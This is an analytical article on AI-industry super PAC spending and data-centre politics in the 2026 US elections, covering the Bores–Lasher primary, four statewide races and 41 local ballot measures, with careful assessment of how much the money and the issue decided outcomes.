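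The legislature had passed a stricter version that June. It would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The causes it covered included biological weapons and an AI that committed crimes without meaningful human involvement. Hochul negotiated that ban out of the law. The final law would give officials earlier warning of a dangerous model, but companies can meet most of its requirements by publishing their plans and reporting their incidents.

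### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with a promised $100 million. It planned to support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back, according to Fortune (2025). Its main aim is to have the federal government override state AI laws.

Four people gave nearly all of Leading the Future's disclosed money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna Brockman, gave $25 million between them. Together, the four gave $75 million of the $80.8 million listed in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of Tech Influence Watch, the campaign finance tracker run by the writer Molly White. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that in April the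 network announced a larger total of more than $140 million. Some of the difference may be in Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, lead its party arms. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, opposes freezing state laws without an adequate federal replacement. Anthropic gave that nonprofit $20 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and five of its employees gave about $3.2 million more to the super PACs, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

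*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for the news site The Intercept, reports that Anthropic has given the nonprofit millions of dollars on condition that none of it is spent on elections. Yet by the end of September the nonprofit had passed about $23 million to the network's two party arms, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*. The condition may cover only some of Anthropic's donations. The nonprofit does not have to disclose its other donors, so outsiders cannot tell exactly whose money paid for the advertisements.

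Each network has a separate super PAC for each party:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | One federal framework that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards, and no freeze on state laws without them |
| Main disclosed donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic and its staff |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

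This lets a network use different names to praise Donald Trump in one state and attack him in another. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission spent about $372,000 in Texas on an advertisement calling Chris Gober, a Republican candidate, a "MAGA warrior". The president of OpenAI, a company many Trump supporters distrust, had helped to pay for the advertisement, though few viewers would have guessed it.

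Both networks also serve their donors' commercial interests. Investors in AI companies gain when those companies have fewer rules to follow. Critics suspect Anthropic of seeking rules that would suit its own business, and White told NPR that the conflict "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic" (Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026)).

### The race in Manhattan

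The seat was open because Jerrold Nadler, first elected in 1992, was retiring. Nadler endorsed Lasher, a former aide, on 9 February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)*. The district has more than six times as many Democrats as Republicans, so the primary was the decisive contest.

Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores by 19 February, when Public First's Democratic arm put its first $450,000 into the race (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026)). By the end, Leading the Future had spent $8.2 million against him and Public First had spent about $15 million supporting him. You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, also backed Bores. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) puts the combined support at around $18 million, which implies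 that about $3 million came from Larsen's group.

Besides the AI companies, the large spenders included Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, who gave $10 million to a super PAC for Lasher, his former aide. Outside groups spent more than $39 million in total, according to *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026).

With nearly all the votes counted, City & State reported these shares:

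| Candidate | Share of the vote |
|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 39% |
| Alex Bores | 35% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 11% |
| Nina Schwalbe | 7% |
| George Conway | 6% |

In the victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" not to expect any influence over Lasher's work to protect children. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and supports a moratorium on building data centres. The two leading candidates agreed so closely about AI that their vote shares can't be used to measure support for regulating it. Voters who wanted strict rules and voters who wanted none both had to choose between them on other grounds.

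### What the advertisements said

An early advertisement against Bores warned of a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules, according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station. It presented Manhattan Democrats with the industry's argument for a federal override. Other attacks were personal and concerned Bores's past work for Palantir, a data-analysis company. Public First's Democratic arm ran advertisements defending him (Political Bytes (2026)). Many Democrats dislike Palantir's work for the government, so his time there could lose him votes among people who liked the RAISE Act.

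The advertising was reportedly about state regulation and the candidate's record, not human extinction. Some of the many mailers may have mentioned extinction, but neither network had much reason to make it the main theme. Doing so would have meant Leading the Future reminding voters of the best argument for the law it disliked. Public First had to win over people who mostly ranked AI well below other issues. Carson, its Democratic leader, preferred to talk about the cost of living and whether the economy worked only for "tech billionaires".

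In other states the networks' advertisements often did not mention AI. The Gober advertisement mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China". In Illinois, advertisements funded by the AI industry praised Democrats for, among other things, voting for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that expanded health insurance. Campaign professionals choose messages they expect to move votes, and here they spent AI companies' money on messages about Trump and health care.

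### Why Bores lost

Leading the Future opposed Bores, who lost by about 4 points. Its advertisements would account for the whole gap if they moved two in every hundred voters from Bores to Lasher. City & State listed OpenAI among the night's winners. But voters also saw advertisements for Bores that cost about twice as much, so crediting the attacks leaves open why the supporting advertisements did less. Attacks may work better, or the spending may have roughly cancelled out, since Bloomberg's $10 million and Leading the Future's $8.2 million come to about $18 million, the same as the spending for Bores.

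The network did not claim credit. When asked about the result, its co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who support a national framework (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, took this as an admission that the attacks had not decided the race. A simpler explanation is that the network did not see the result as much of a success, because the winner had co-sponsored the RAISE Act.

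Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology trade group, suggested in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) that Leading the Future may have cared less about this seat than about frightening other politicians. The campaign would show legislators what to expect if they led a push for regulation without the industry's agreement. On the same day as the New York primary, though, Doug Fiefia won a Republican contest for the Utah Senate after defying the White House over an AI transparency bill and attacking AI super PACs. Other politicians may still have been deterred, but election results would not show who had quietly dropped a bill.

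Calvin thinks the attacks backfired. According to Calvin, Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and the backlash brought the candidate "within a few thousand votes" of the seat. Bores later said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's article.

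The attacks surely made Bores better known, and they gave Anthropic's allies a reason to spend. But a little-known candidate who finishes second in a crowded primary has usually started in single digits, whether or not there was a backlash. His rise also coincided with about $18 million of favourable advertising. Bores's claim about the issue is harder to judge. Rogelberg cites a national Blue Rose Research survey in which AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39. The survey does not show what caused the rise, and one primary in Manhattan is unlikely to account for much of it.

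Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. Nadler, Hochul and Bloomberg all supported him, and he represented the Upper West Side in the state legislature, as Nadler had for decades in Congress. Bores came from the East Side. Rogelberg notes that Lasher was expected to win. In a televised debate in June, the candidates argued about big technology companies and about who would be Trump's toughest opponent (Izaguirre (2026)), which probably mattered more to most Democrats.

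These ordinary advantages are the best explanation for the result, because they would have made Lasher the favourite even if no AI company had spent anything. The attacks may still have affected the outcome, since almost anything could have made the difference in a race this close. The backfire theory explains Bores's fame more convincingly than his share of the vote. He became a national figure because of Leading the Future, but nobody can say whether he would have finished higher or lower if both networks had stayed away.

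### Scott Wiener in California

Scott Wiener, a California state senator from San Francisco and another well-known author of AI safety laws, ran for the House in 2026. He had written SB 1047, a bill to regulate advanced AI that the governor vetoed in 2024. If Leading the Future wanted to punish the leaders of the push for state regulation, Wiener was as obvious a target as Bores.

Leading the Future made no comparable effort against Wiener in California. It spent $8.2 million opposing Democrats in the whole cycle, nearly all of it on attacks against Bores. None of the eight candidates on whom it spent most was running in California, which suggests that it did not spend heavily to help one of Wiener's opponents either. Wiener was also not among the eight candidates on whom Public First spent most. Rogelberg reported in late June, three weeks after California's primary, that the New York race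 was the only one in the country where the two sides had fought each other.

The contrast weakens the idea that the network had a fixed policy of punishing regulators. It may have chosen Bores because an open seat with a crowded field looked easier to influence, whereas Wiener had been winning elections in San Francisco for years. The publicity that the first attacks brought Bores may also have made it wary of attacking Wiener. Comparing the two candidates' results would not settle whether campaign spending works, because the states have different kinds of primary. California puts candidates of all parties on one ballot, and the top two advance to the November election.

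### The turn to safe seats

By 9 July Leading the Future had spent $24.7 million and Public First $20.8 million, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*. About a third of Leading the Future's spending and nearly two-thirds of Public First's went on Bores. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Leading the Future's main committee still held $31.5 million at the end of June, after sending $10 million to each of its party arms, and that the group promised to keep building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions".

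The expected surge in general election spending did not happen. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races and Public First had spent $1.1 million. Sledge calculated that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending in the cycle had gone to contested general election races. About 31% of Leading the Future's $7.4 million, or $2.3 million, went to competitive races, all of it to support Darline Graham, the Republican who later lost the Senate race in South Carolina.

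Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors corporate influence, thinks the companies underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI systems that might "automate jobs and maybe kill us all". A poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio supports part of his view. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate they knew had help from an AI super PAC. But Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants tougher regulation, paid for the poll, and most voters never learn who funded an advertisement. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

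The networks could also have been seeking goodwill from a future member of Congress, since giving a few hundred thousand dollars to someone who is certain to win carries little risk, whatever the public thinks of AI. Leading the Future did campaign on the subject to some extent. In mid-October it began running advertisements through Building the Future, a new super PAC it had set up to support candidates in favour of data centres. That committee spent $2.5 million.

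Leading the Future's suppliers are harder to identify. The network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny. In May the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained that this concealed which consultants and advertisers the network was paying and broke federal disclosure rules. The network says its methods are legal. The Federal Election Commission, which would have to rule on the complaint, did not have enough members to act.

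### Reconciling the totals

Press reports give very different totals for AI campaign money, mostly because they count different groups over different periods. Sledge covers the two main networks up to 26 October. White's tracker covers every AI super PAC in federal races, including Larsen's and several smaller ones, and Stan cites its figure of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. WIRED, the technology magazine, counted only Leading the Future's general election spending, which Stan gives as about $10 million. That is $2.6 million more than Sledge's figure, a gap that spending in the last week of the campaign could plausibly explain.

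The largest reported total, $250 million, comes from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Most of it, about $170 million, came from the cryptocurrency industry, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). The remaining amount, roughly $80 million, is close to the tracker's $79 million for AI.

| Count | Whose money | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
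| Sledge | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries | To late October | $50.7 million |
| Sledge | The same two networks, general election | To 26 October | $8.5 million |
| WIRED | Leading the Future, general election | Whole campaign | About $10 million |
| White's tracker | All AI super PACs, 68 seats | Whole cycle | $79 million |
| White | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs | Whole cycle | $250 million |

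The figures for Bores vary for similar reasons. Sledge's $21.3 million covers both networks, for and against him. Rogelberg's $27 million also includes other groups on Bores's side, such as Larsen's. Even for Public First alone, White's tracker shows $13.2 million and Transformer's shows $15.03 million. Both sites compiled their numbers long after the vote, so new spending cannot explain the gap. Transformer replaces original reports with amended ones, according to its *About This Tracker*, and the two trackers may handle corrections differently.

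### What a win rate hides

A super PAC that spends mostly in safe seats will nearly always have a high win rate. The clearest example is Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency super PAC and the model for Leading the Future. After the midterms, a Fairshake spokesman said its side had won 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White separated the races by how competitive they were and found that Fairshake had won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

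If Fairshake's money had made no difference, its 74 favourites would still have won, and so would about nine of its candidates in the 18 competitive races, if those were coin tosses. That makes 83 wins out of 92, or 90%, which is almost exactly the rate Fairshake advertised. Its record looks worse when measured by spending, since about half of its $154.5 million backed candidates who lost.

The same caution applies to Leading the Future, which spread $37.6 million over 50 races. Kovacevich noted that most of the candidates AI groups supported were incumbents, who usually win anyway. Competitive races are a better test. White counts a race as competitive if independent forecasters rated it a toss-up or only leaning to one side (White, in *Election results*). By the morning after the election, twelve such races had been decided, and the side that AI or cryptocurrency super PACs supported had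 lost nine of them.

Three of the twelve drew only cryptocurrency money. In the other nine, AI groups had spent something in the primary or the general election:

- Their candidates lost six, including the South Carolina Senate race and a House seat in Alabama, where Public First had spent $960,000 on the Republican in the primary.
- They got the result they wanted in two. In Colorado, Public First spent $600,000 against a Republican incumbent who lost, and in Nebraska it had supported a Republican senator who kept his seat.
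- They were on opposite sides in North Carolina, where Leading the Future had backed a Republican in the primary and Guardrails Alliance helped to defeat her in November.

Public First overstated the results of nine races when it called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". All six losing candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats won widely, and groups on both sides of the regulation debate had backed them. Several of the sums were also tiny for a Senate campaign, such as $81,000 in Kansas. The AI groups probably lost these races because they had supported Republicans, not because voters were punishing candidates for taking AI money.

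## The Ohio, South Carolina, Texas and Wisconsin races of November 2026

The AI super PACs often avoided mentioning AI, but candidates talked about data centres at length. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, almost five times what all the AI super PACs spent on federal races. Democrats who attacked data centres won in Ohio, South Carolina and Texas. In Wisconsin, the Republican attacked them first and lost. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credited voters' anger over data centres with helping the Democrats to victory. Trump had carried all four states in 2024, and data centres probably account for only a small part of the Democrats' gains since then.

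| Contest | Democrat | Republican | Democratic lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, Senate | Sherrod Brown, 50.2% | Jon Husted, 44.9% | 5.3 points |
| South Carolina, Senate | Annie Andrews, 51.1% | Darline Graham, 46.6% | 4.5 points |
| Texas, governor | Gina Hinojosa, 52.8% | Greg Abbott, 45.7% | 7.1 points |
| Texas, Senate | James Talarico, 55.1% | Ken Paxton, 43.0% | 12.1 points |
| Texas, agriculture commissioner | Clayton Tucker, 51.3% | Nate Sheets, 46.6% | 4.7 points |
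| Wisconsin, governor | David Crowley, 53.9% | Tom Tiffany, 45.9% | 8.0 points |

### Ohio

Ohio held a special election for the last two years of JD Vance's Senate term. The governor had appointed Jon Husted, then lieutenant governor, to the seat in January 2025. Husted's opponent, Sherrod Brown, had served three terms in the Senate and built his career on defending workers, but lost his seat in 2024.

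Brown called Husted "the face of data centers". As lieutenant governor, Husted had backed tax breaks for the industry. In an advertisement quoted by Newsweek, Brown said that one of the world's largest data centres was being built in Wood County, in the north-west of the state, because Husted "gave away $2.5 billion to these out of state corporations and billionaires". A lieutenant governor can't hand out tax revenue alone, so "gave away" exaggerates Husted's role. The charge still fit Brown's long-standing argument that politicians favour corporations over workers, and a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres.

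Husted could reply that he had sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, which aimed to stop households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need. But the bill failed before the election, and it did not address Brown's complaint about tax breaks.

Reports on election night put Brown about 2 points ahead with almost nine-tenths of the vote counted, and his lead later grew to 5.3 points. Zuckerman and Tobias (2026), in *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio's 2026 U.S. Senate election*, wrote that affordability and the expansion of data centres had "played heavily" in the campaign. That describes what the candidates argued about, which may differ from what influenced voters. *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats' Senate chances* (Stevenson, 2026) quotes David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, who thought the biggest factor was that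 Trump's popularity had "plummeted". He also thought economic worries had made the state more competitive. The article does not mention data centres.

### South Carolina

Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina died on 11 July, just after winning the Republican primary for the seat he had held for more than two decades. Two days later, on Trump's recommendation, the governor appointed his sister, Darline Graham, who had previously served on the state's Commission for the Blind. She won a hurried second primary with 52.5% in the runoff, but lost the November election after less than four months in office.

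Her opponent, the paediatrician Annie Andrews, ran advertisements attacking her as "Data Center Darline". According to Newsweek, they portrayed Graham as the president's puppet, more interested in promoting his data centres than in lowering living costs. Graham had little time to build a record on data centres, so the label depended mostly on her ties to Trump and the industry. AI groups had spent nearly $4.1 million to help her by White's count, or $4.5 million by Newsweek's.

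Annie Andrews became the first Democrat to win a Senate race in South Carolina since 1998. Trump had won the state by 17.9 points in 2024, and Lindsey Graham had won his Senate race by 10.3 in 2020, according to *Annie Andrews Beats Darline Graham, Delivering South Carolina Shock* (Silverman and Frank, 2026).

On the same day, the Republican Alan Wilson won the governorship by 4.5 points. He received about 99,000 more votes than Graham, while Andrews received about 83,000 more than Jermaine Johnson, the Democrat who ran for governor. Tens of thousands of people must have voted for both Wilson and Andrews, so the Republicans lost votes for reasons specific to the Senate race. The attack over data centres may have been one reason, but Graham's qualifications had also come under scrutiny during the campaign, and some voters may have disliked seeing a Senate seat pass from brother to sister.

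### Texas

Democrats won at least six statewide contests in Texas, and many of their candidates campaigned on data centres. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, wanted to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centres. Good Jobs First, a group that studies business subsidies, projects that the exemption will cost nearly $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic candidate for governor, called on Governor Greg Abbott to impose a moratorium until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions.

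The tax break gave Democrats an argument in rural counties, where they usually do badly. Matthew Rodriguez, co-founder of an El Paso community group, told Ruddock people there had noticed that the politicians closing their schools for lack of money were also giving billions to data centres. He compared it to "kicking rural Texas while they were down".

Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat elected agriculture commissioner since 1986, said his pledge to fight data centres was critical to his victory. According to ABC News, Tucker said ranchers everywhere feared data centres as an existential threat to their dwindling water supplies. This was the closest any reported campaign message in the four states came to the subject of human survival, and none was about superintelligence.

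Tucker's account of his victory is hard to reconcile with the other results. He won by 4.7 points, while the other five Democrats won by between 5.1 and 12.1 points. A Democrat who had ignored data centres would probably have won too. Tucker's pledge could still have reduced the party's losses in ranching counties while making little difference in the cities, where most Texans live.

### Wisconsin

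In the Wisconsin governor's race, Tom Tiffany, a Republican congressman and one of Trump's most loyal allies, attacked his Democratic opponent, David Crowley, for being too friendly to data centres. Crowley, who ran Milwaukee County, had won his primary on 11 August by less than half a point. A week later, Tiffany was calling him "Data Center David Crowley" in television advertisements (Calvi, 2026, *Wisconsin governor race*).

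Crowley had opposed any moratorium, but under pressure from Tiffany he supported one and promised to abolish Wisconsin's sales tax exemption for data centre operators and developers. TMJ4 News' *Wisconsin governor's race tackles AI guardrails and data centers* (2026) reported in late September that both men were also taking positions on AI more generally.

Tiffany was in an awkward position because Trump, who had endorsed him, published his "backwards and poor" post two weeks after the advertisements appeared. *David Crowley Trumps Tom Tiffany, Wins Gubernatorial Race* (Jannene, 2026) reports that Tiffany tried to distance himself from some of Trump's less popular policies. He also promised to freeze property taxes and return the state's $3 billion surplus to taxpayers. Crowley talked about affordability, schools, health care and child care, and reminded voters that Tiffany supported Trump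 and the war in Iran. Tiffany raised more than $26 million between July and late September, most of it from three billionaires.

Crowley won by 8 points, the largest margin in a Wisconsin governor's race since 1998, and Tiffany conceded that night. The result is evidence against the theory that hostility to data centres can win an election alone, because Tiffany had made them an issue while Crowley still opposed a moratorium. Crowley later changed his position, which is better evidence that he feared the issue than that it would have beaten him. He would probably have won without the switch, since he had 8 points to spare and Marquette University's final poll put Trump's approval in the state at 38%.

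### Advertising and the winners' positions

The $380 million figure for television advertisements comes from AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising. Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one, so they paid for at least $285 million of it. Newsweek gives a much lower figure, $140 million, for advertising against data centres by Democratic campaigns and their allies. AdImpact counted advertisements that mentioned data centres, some of which may have been mainly about other subjects. Newsweek may have counted only those whose main purpose was to attack data centres.

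Even the larger total is small by 2026 standards. The Columbus Dispatch reported that spending on advertising of all kinds in Ohio's Senate race alone exceeded $500 million, according to Stevenson.

Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI, told Newsweek that the election was "about costs and corruption". Data centres gave candidates an example of both, because voters could see companies receive tax breaks while their own electricity bills rose. An advertisement about data centres could therefore win over voters who cared mainly about prices, which helps to explain why Democrats spent so much on an issue that few voters put first.

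Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs, examined the positions of the 34 candidates for governor whose victories the Associated Press had called. It found that 32 support stronger regulation of data centres or restrictions on them, and 12 support bans or moratoriums, including Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia, who wants to pause construction across the state. Georgia's Democrats also won a third seat on the Public Service Commission, giving them their first majority since 1996.

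The figure of 32 out of 34 is a useful guide to policy but weak evidence of why these candidates won. "Stronger regulation" could mean anything from making data centres pay for power lines to banning them. More importantly, Data Center Watch's published figures leave out the losing candidates. Tiffany lost after attacking data centres, and if most other losing candidates also wanted stricter rules, the position gave the winners no advantage.

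### Newsweek's count of AI boosters

Newsweek's count of 13 AI boosters among 15 defeated House Republicans has the same weakness. Newsweek does not report how many Republicans in competitive seats were boosters, or how many of those boosters kept their seats. Both numbers are needed to judge whether the defeated boosters lost because they supported AI.

Suppose, for example, that 40 House Republicans defended competitive seats and 15 of them lost, 13 of whom were boosters. The same result could mean opposite things:

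| Invented case | Boosters who lost | Other Republicans who lost |
|---|---|---|
| 35 of the 40 were boosters | 13 of 35 (37%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 20 of the 40 were boosters | 13 of 20 (65%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |

Boosters were slightly less likely to lose than their colleagues in the first case, and more than six times as likely in the second. Most Republicans in Congress support AI, so the first case may well be closer to the truth, but members in competitive seats could differ from the rest of the party.

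The "booster" label can also mislead, because a congressman could earn a high overall score without having done much for data centres. Newsweek published the count the day after the election, so it may be incomplete. Democrats took three Republican House seats in Ohio, but of the Republicans who held them, only Mike Carey is among the 13 boosters Newsweek names.

Newsweek states that two of the five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", had booster scores, but two out of five is 40%. It seems to have reached 60% by also counting Darline Graham, whom it mentions because AI groups supported her, not because of her score. One of the two boosters it names, Ashley Hinson of Iowa, was a House member running for the Senate, not a senator.

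### Candidates on the same ballot

A better test is to compare Democrats who ran in the same state on the same day. They faced the same economy and president, so differences in their results mostly reflect the candidates and their campaigns. If attacking data centres won many votes, the candidates who did it most should have run ahead of the others.

| State | Candidate who faced or made the attack | Lead | Other Democrats on the ballot |
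|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Brown, Senate | +5.3 | Governor +8.3, secretary of state +3.5, treasurer +1.1, attorney general +0.6, auditor −1.6 |
| South Carolina | Andrews, Senate | +4.5 | Governor −4.5, secretary of state −6.0 |
| Texas | Tucker, agriculture commissioner | +4.7 | Senate +12.1, governor +7.1, attorney general +6.4, lieutenant governor +6.1, comptroller +5.1 |
| Wisconsin | Crowley, governor | +8.0 | Attorney general +9.3, secretary of state +5.0, treasurer +3.6 |

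Only South Carolina shows a clear advantage. Andrews did 9 points better than her party's candidate for governor, though Graham's weaknesses could explain much of that.

In Ohio, Brown's lead was about 4 points better than the average Democratic margin for the four lower offices, but he has always been more popular than his party there. He lost by 3.6 points in 2024, when Trump won the state by 11.2, so he ran more than 7 points ahead of Kamala Harris before data centres had become a major issue. The comparison is rough, because voters know much less about candidates for treasurer than about candidates for president, but it shows no sign that his advantage over his party grew in 2026. Amy Acton, the Democrat who won the governorship, did 3 points better than Brown.

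If voters blamed the whole Republican Party for data centres, every Democrat would have gained, and these comparisons within a state would not show it. This is a real possibility in Texas, where data centres featured in Democratic platforms all the way down the ballot.

### The national swing, Trump and crypto money

Democrats gained so much across the country that most of these results can be explained without data centres. They won eight Senate seats from Republicans in states that Trump had carried. In South Carolina, Democrats lost the combined vote in the seven House races by 2.6 points, after losing it by about 21 in 2024, a swing of more than 18 points. "Data Center Darline" was not a candidate in any of those races. In Ohio, Democrats won both state Supreme Court seats up for election, even though judges seldom campaign on data centres.

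The most obvious cause of the national swing is Trump's unpopularity. Before the vote, Niven described Trump as 20 points "underwater", meaning his disapproval rating was 20 points higher than his approval rating. Republican strategists nevertheless put him at the centre of their campaign, hoping his supporters would turn out. MAGA Inc, a super PAC linked to Trump, spent hundreds of millions of dollars promoting him and his agenda, according to Newsweek.

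It is hard to separate opposition to Trump from opposition to data centres, because he was the industry's best-known defender. Andrews's advertisements attacked Graham over both at once. A voter who disliked Graham may have been reacting to Trump, the data centres or the price of electricity, and probably could not say how much each mattered.

White reports that the cryptocurrency industry spent more than $64 million opposing Brown and supporting Husted in Ohio, the most it has ever spent on a single race. Brown still won, with a lead of 5.3 points. If the spending helped Husted, the other factors favouring Brown were stronger than that lead suggests. If it had no effect, that is a reason to doubt how much other advertising achieved, including Brown's on data centres. The industry also backed the losing side in the Texas Senate race, where it spent $1.4 million.

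### How small an effect would have been enough?

Data centres would have had to change more votes to decide some of these races than others. In South Carolina, Andrews beat Graham by 91,810 votes, so Graham would have won if about 46,000 of Andrews's voters, or one in 44 of all voters, had chosen him instead. Nationally, about a quarter of voters told the Associated Press that data centres were crucial to their vote. If that was also true in South Carolina, data centres would have decided the race if they had led one in eleven of those voters to switch from Graham to Andrews.

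That is possible, but many of the people who called the issue crucial were presumably Democrats who would have voted for Andrews anyway. In the Texas Senate race, about a quarter of the voters who considered data centres crucial would have had to switch, which is much less likely.

Blue Rose Research's message tests suggest a smaller effect, a gain of 0.6 points for a Democrat who attacked data centres over costs. If all of that support came from the Republican, the Democrat's margin would improve by 1.2 points, too little to change the winner of any contest in the first table. It could have decided a closer race, such as Ohio's attorney general race, which the Democrat won by about 28,000 votes out of 4.5 million. Months of advertising might have a larger effect than a single survey message, or a smaller one, since opponents respond and viewers stop paying attention.

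Nobody seems to have published a county or precinct study of these four races in the month after the election. Such a study would compare places near a data centre with similar places further away:

local effect = swing near data centres − swing in similar places elsewhere

If precincts close to the Wood County site swung 19 points towards the Democrats, for instance, and otherwise similar precincts swung 16, the site's estimated effect would be 3 points. Similar precincts are hard to find, because companies choose sites with cheap land and good power lines, and the voters there may have been changing their minds for other reasons.

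Even a well-designed study that compares the swing near data centres with the swing elsewhere would miss some of the effect. People far from any data centre saw the same television advertisements, and many of them pay the same utility for electricity. If the advertisements and bills moved votes equally everywhere, subtracting one swing from the other would remove their effect, and the study could find no local difference even if Republicans had lost votes over data centres throughout the state.

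South Carolina is therefore the only one of the four states where data centres could plausibly have decided a major race, and even there Graham's other weaknesses explain the result at least as well. In Ohio the issue may have added to Brown's lead. In Texas and Wisconsin the Democrats would very probably have won without it.

### What the winners and the industry did next

Two days after the election, Crowley said he was discussing what to propose when he takes office. The ideas he described to the Associated Press included making developers disclose how much water and energy they use, requiring a community's support before a project can go ahead, and protecting ratepayers and taxpayers from the cost of supplying that water and energy. The AP's examples did not include the moratorium he had come to support during the campaign. Democrats also won both chambers of Wisconsin's legislature,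 which should make it easier for him to pass his proposals. Acton will have a harder time in Ohio, where Republicans kept control of the legislature.

Wall Street analysts expected the election results to slow data center construction in some places, according to CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026). Governors and legislatures can slow construction without banning it, since a company choosing between two states may avoid the one whose rules are about to change.

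On the same day as Crowley's interview, OpenAI published a list of new commitments to the communities where it develops data centres. The commitments are voluntary, like the ratepayer pledge it signed at the White House in March. OpenAI also asked federal, state and local politicians to write "clear rules for how the industry builds". If OpenAI expects regulation, it has good reason to help shape it, because rules about disclosure and local benefits would be much easier for it to live with than a moratorium.

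The Data Center Coalition, an industry association, agreed that developers need to build trust with communities and officials. Dan Diorio of the coalition said he expected the winners to try to deliver the moratoriums they had promised, and warned of "real world consequences". He said communities could miss out on tax revenue and payments from technology companies, and argued that data centres also encourage investment in American manufacturing.

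His warning is more convincing for towns that collect property tax than for states that exempt the industry from sales tax. If Texas ended its exemption and companies kept building there, the state would collect sales tax it now gives up. If they left, Texas would gain no sales tax from them, and the towns that had hoped to host them would miss out on the property tax.

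## Forty-one local votes on data centres in November 2026

On the day of the midterms, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and sided with opponents on 40 of them. These votes are better evidence of what people think of data centres than the races for senator or governor, because nobody had to weigh the issue against a candidate's party or record. But most of the places that voted already had an organised opposition, so the results are weaker evidence of national opinion.

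### What the measures proposed

Bonatesta (2026) covers all 41 local votes in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for the election encyclopaedia Ballotpedia. Ohio had 21, Illinois seven, Maine four and Kansas three. California, Florida, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota and Wisconsin had one each.

| Kind of measure | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ban | 5 | Ohio 3, California 1, Florida 1 | All passed |
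| Partial ban, such as a size limit | 12 | Ohio 8, Kansas 3, Maine 1 | All passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | All passed |
| Zoning | 7 | Ohio 6, Nevada 1 | 2 restrictions passed, 5 permissions failed |
| Advisory question | 9 | Illinois 7, New Jersey 1, Ohio 1 | 2 against data centres passed, 7 in favour failed |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Ohio 1, Wisconsin 1 | Both passed |
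| Financial guarantee from developers | 1 | Ohio | Passed |
| Terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Ohio | Failed |
| Extra review of large projects | 1 | North Dakota | Failed |

Nine Ohio communities passed measures modelled on a limit of 25 megawatts (MW), according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*. The limit comes from a state constitutional amendment that the campaign group Conserve Ohio hopes to put to voters in 2027. A 25 MW limit would keep out the big AI sites but allow most traditional data centres. News outlets disagree about which measures count as complete bans. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five in Ohio, while Bonatesta counts three, probably because some bans have narrow exceptions.

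Opponents of data centres won 27 votes in which the majority voted yes and 13 in which the majority voted no. Neither a habit of agreeing with whatever the ballot proposes nor a habit of rejecting change would alone explain both sets of results. Voters seem to have understood which answer would restrict data centres.

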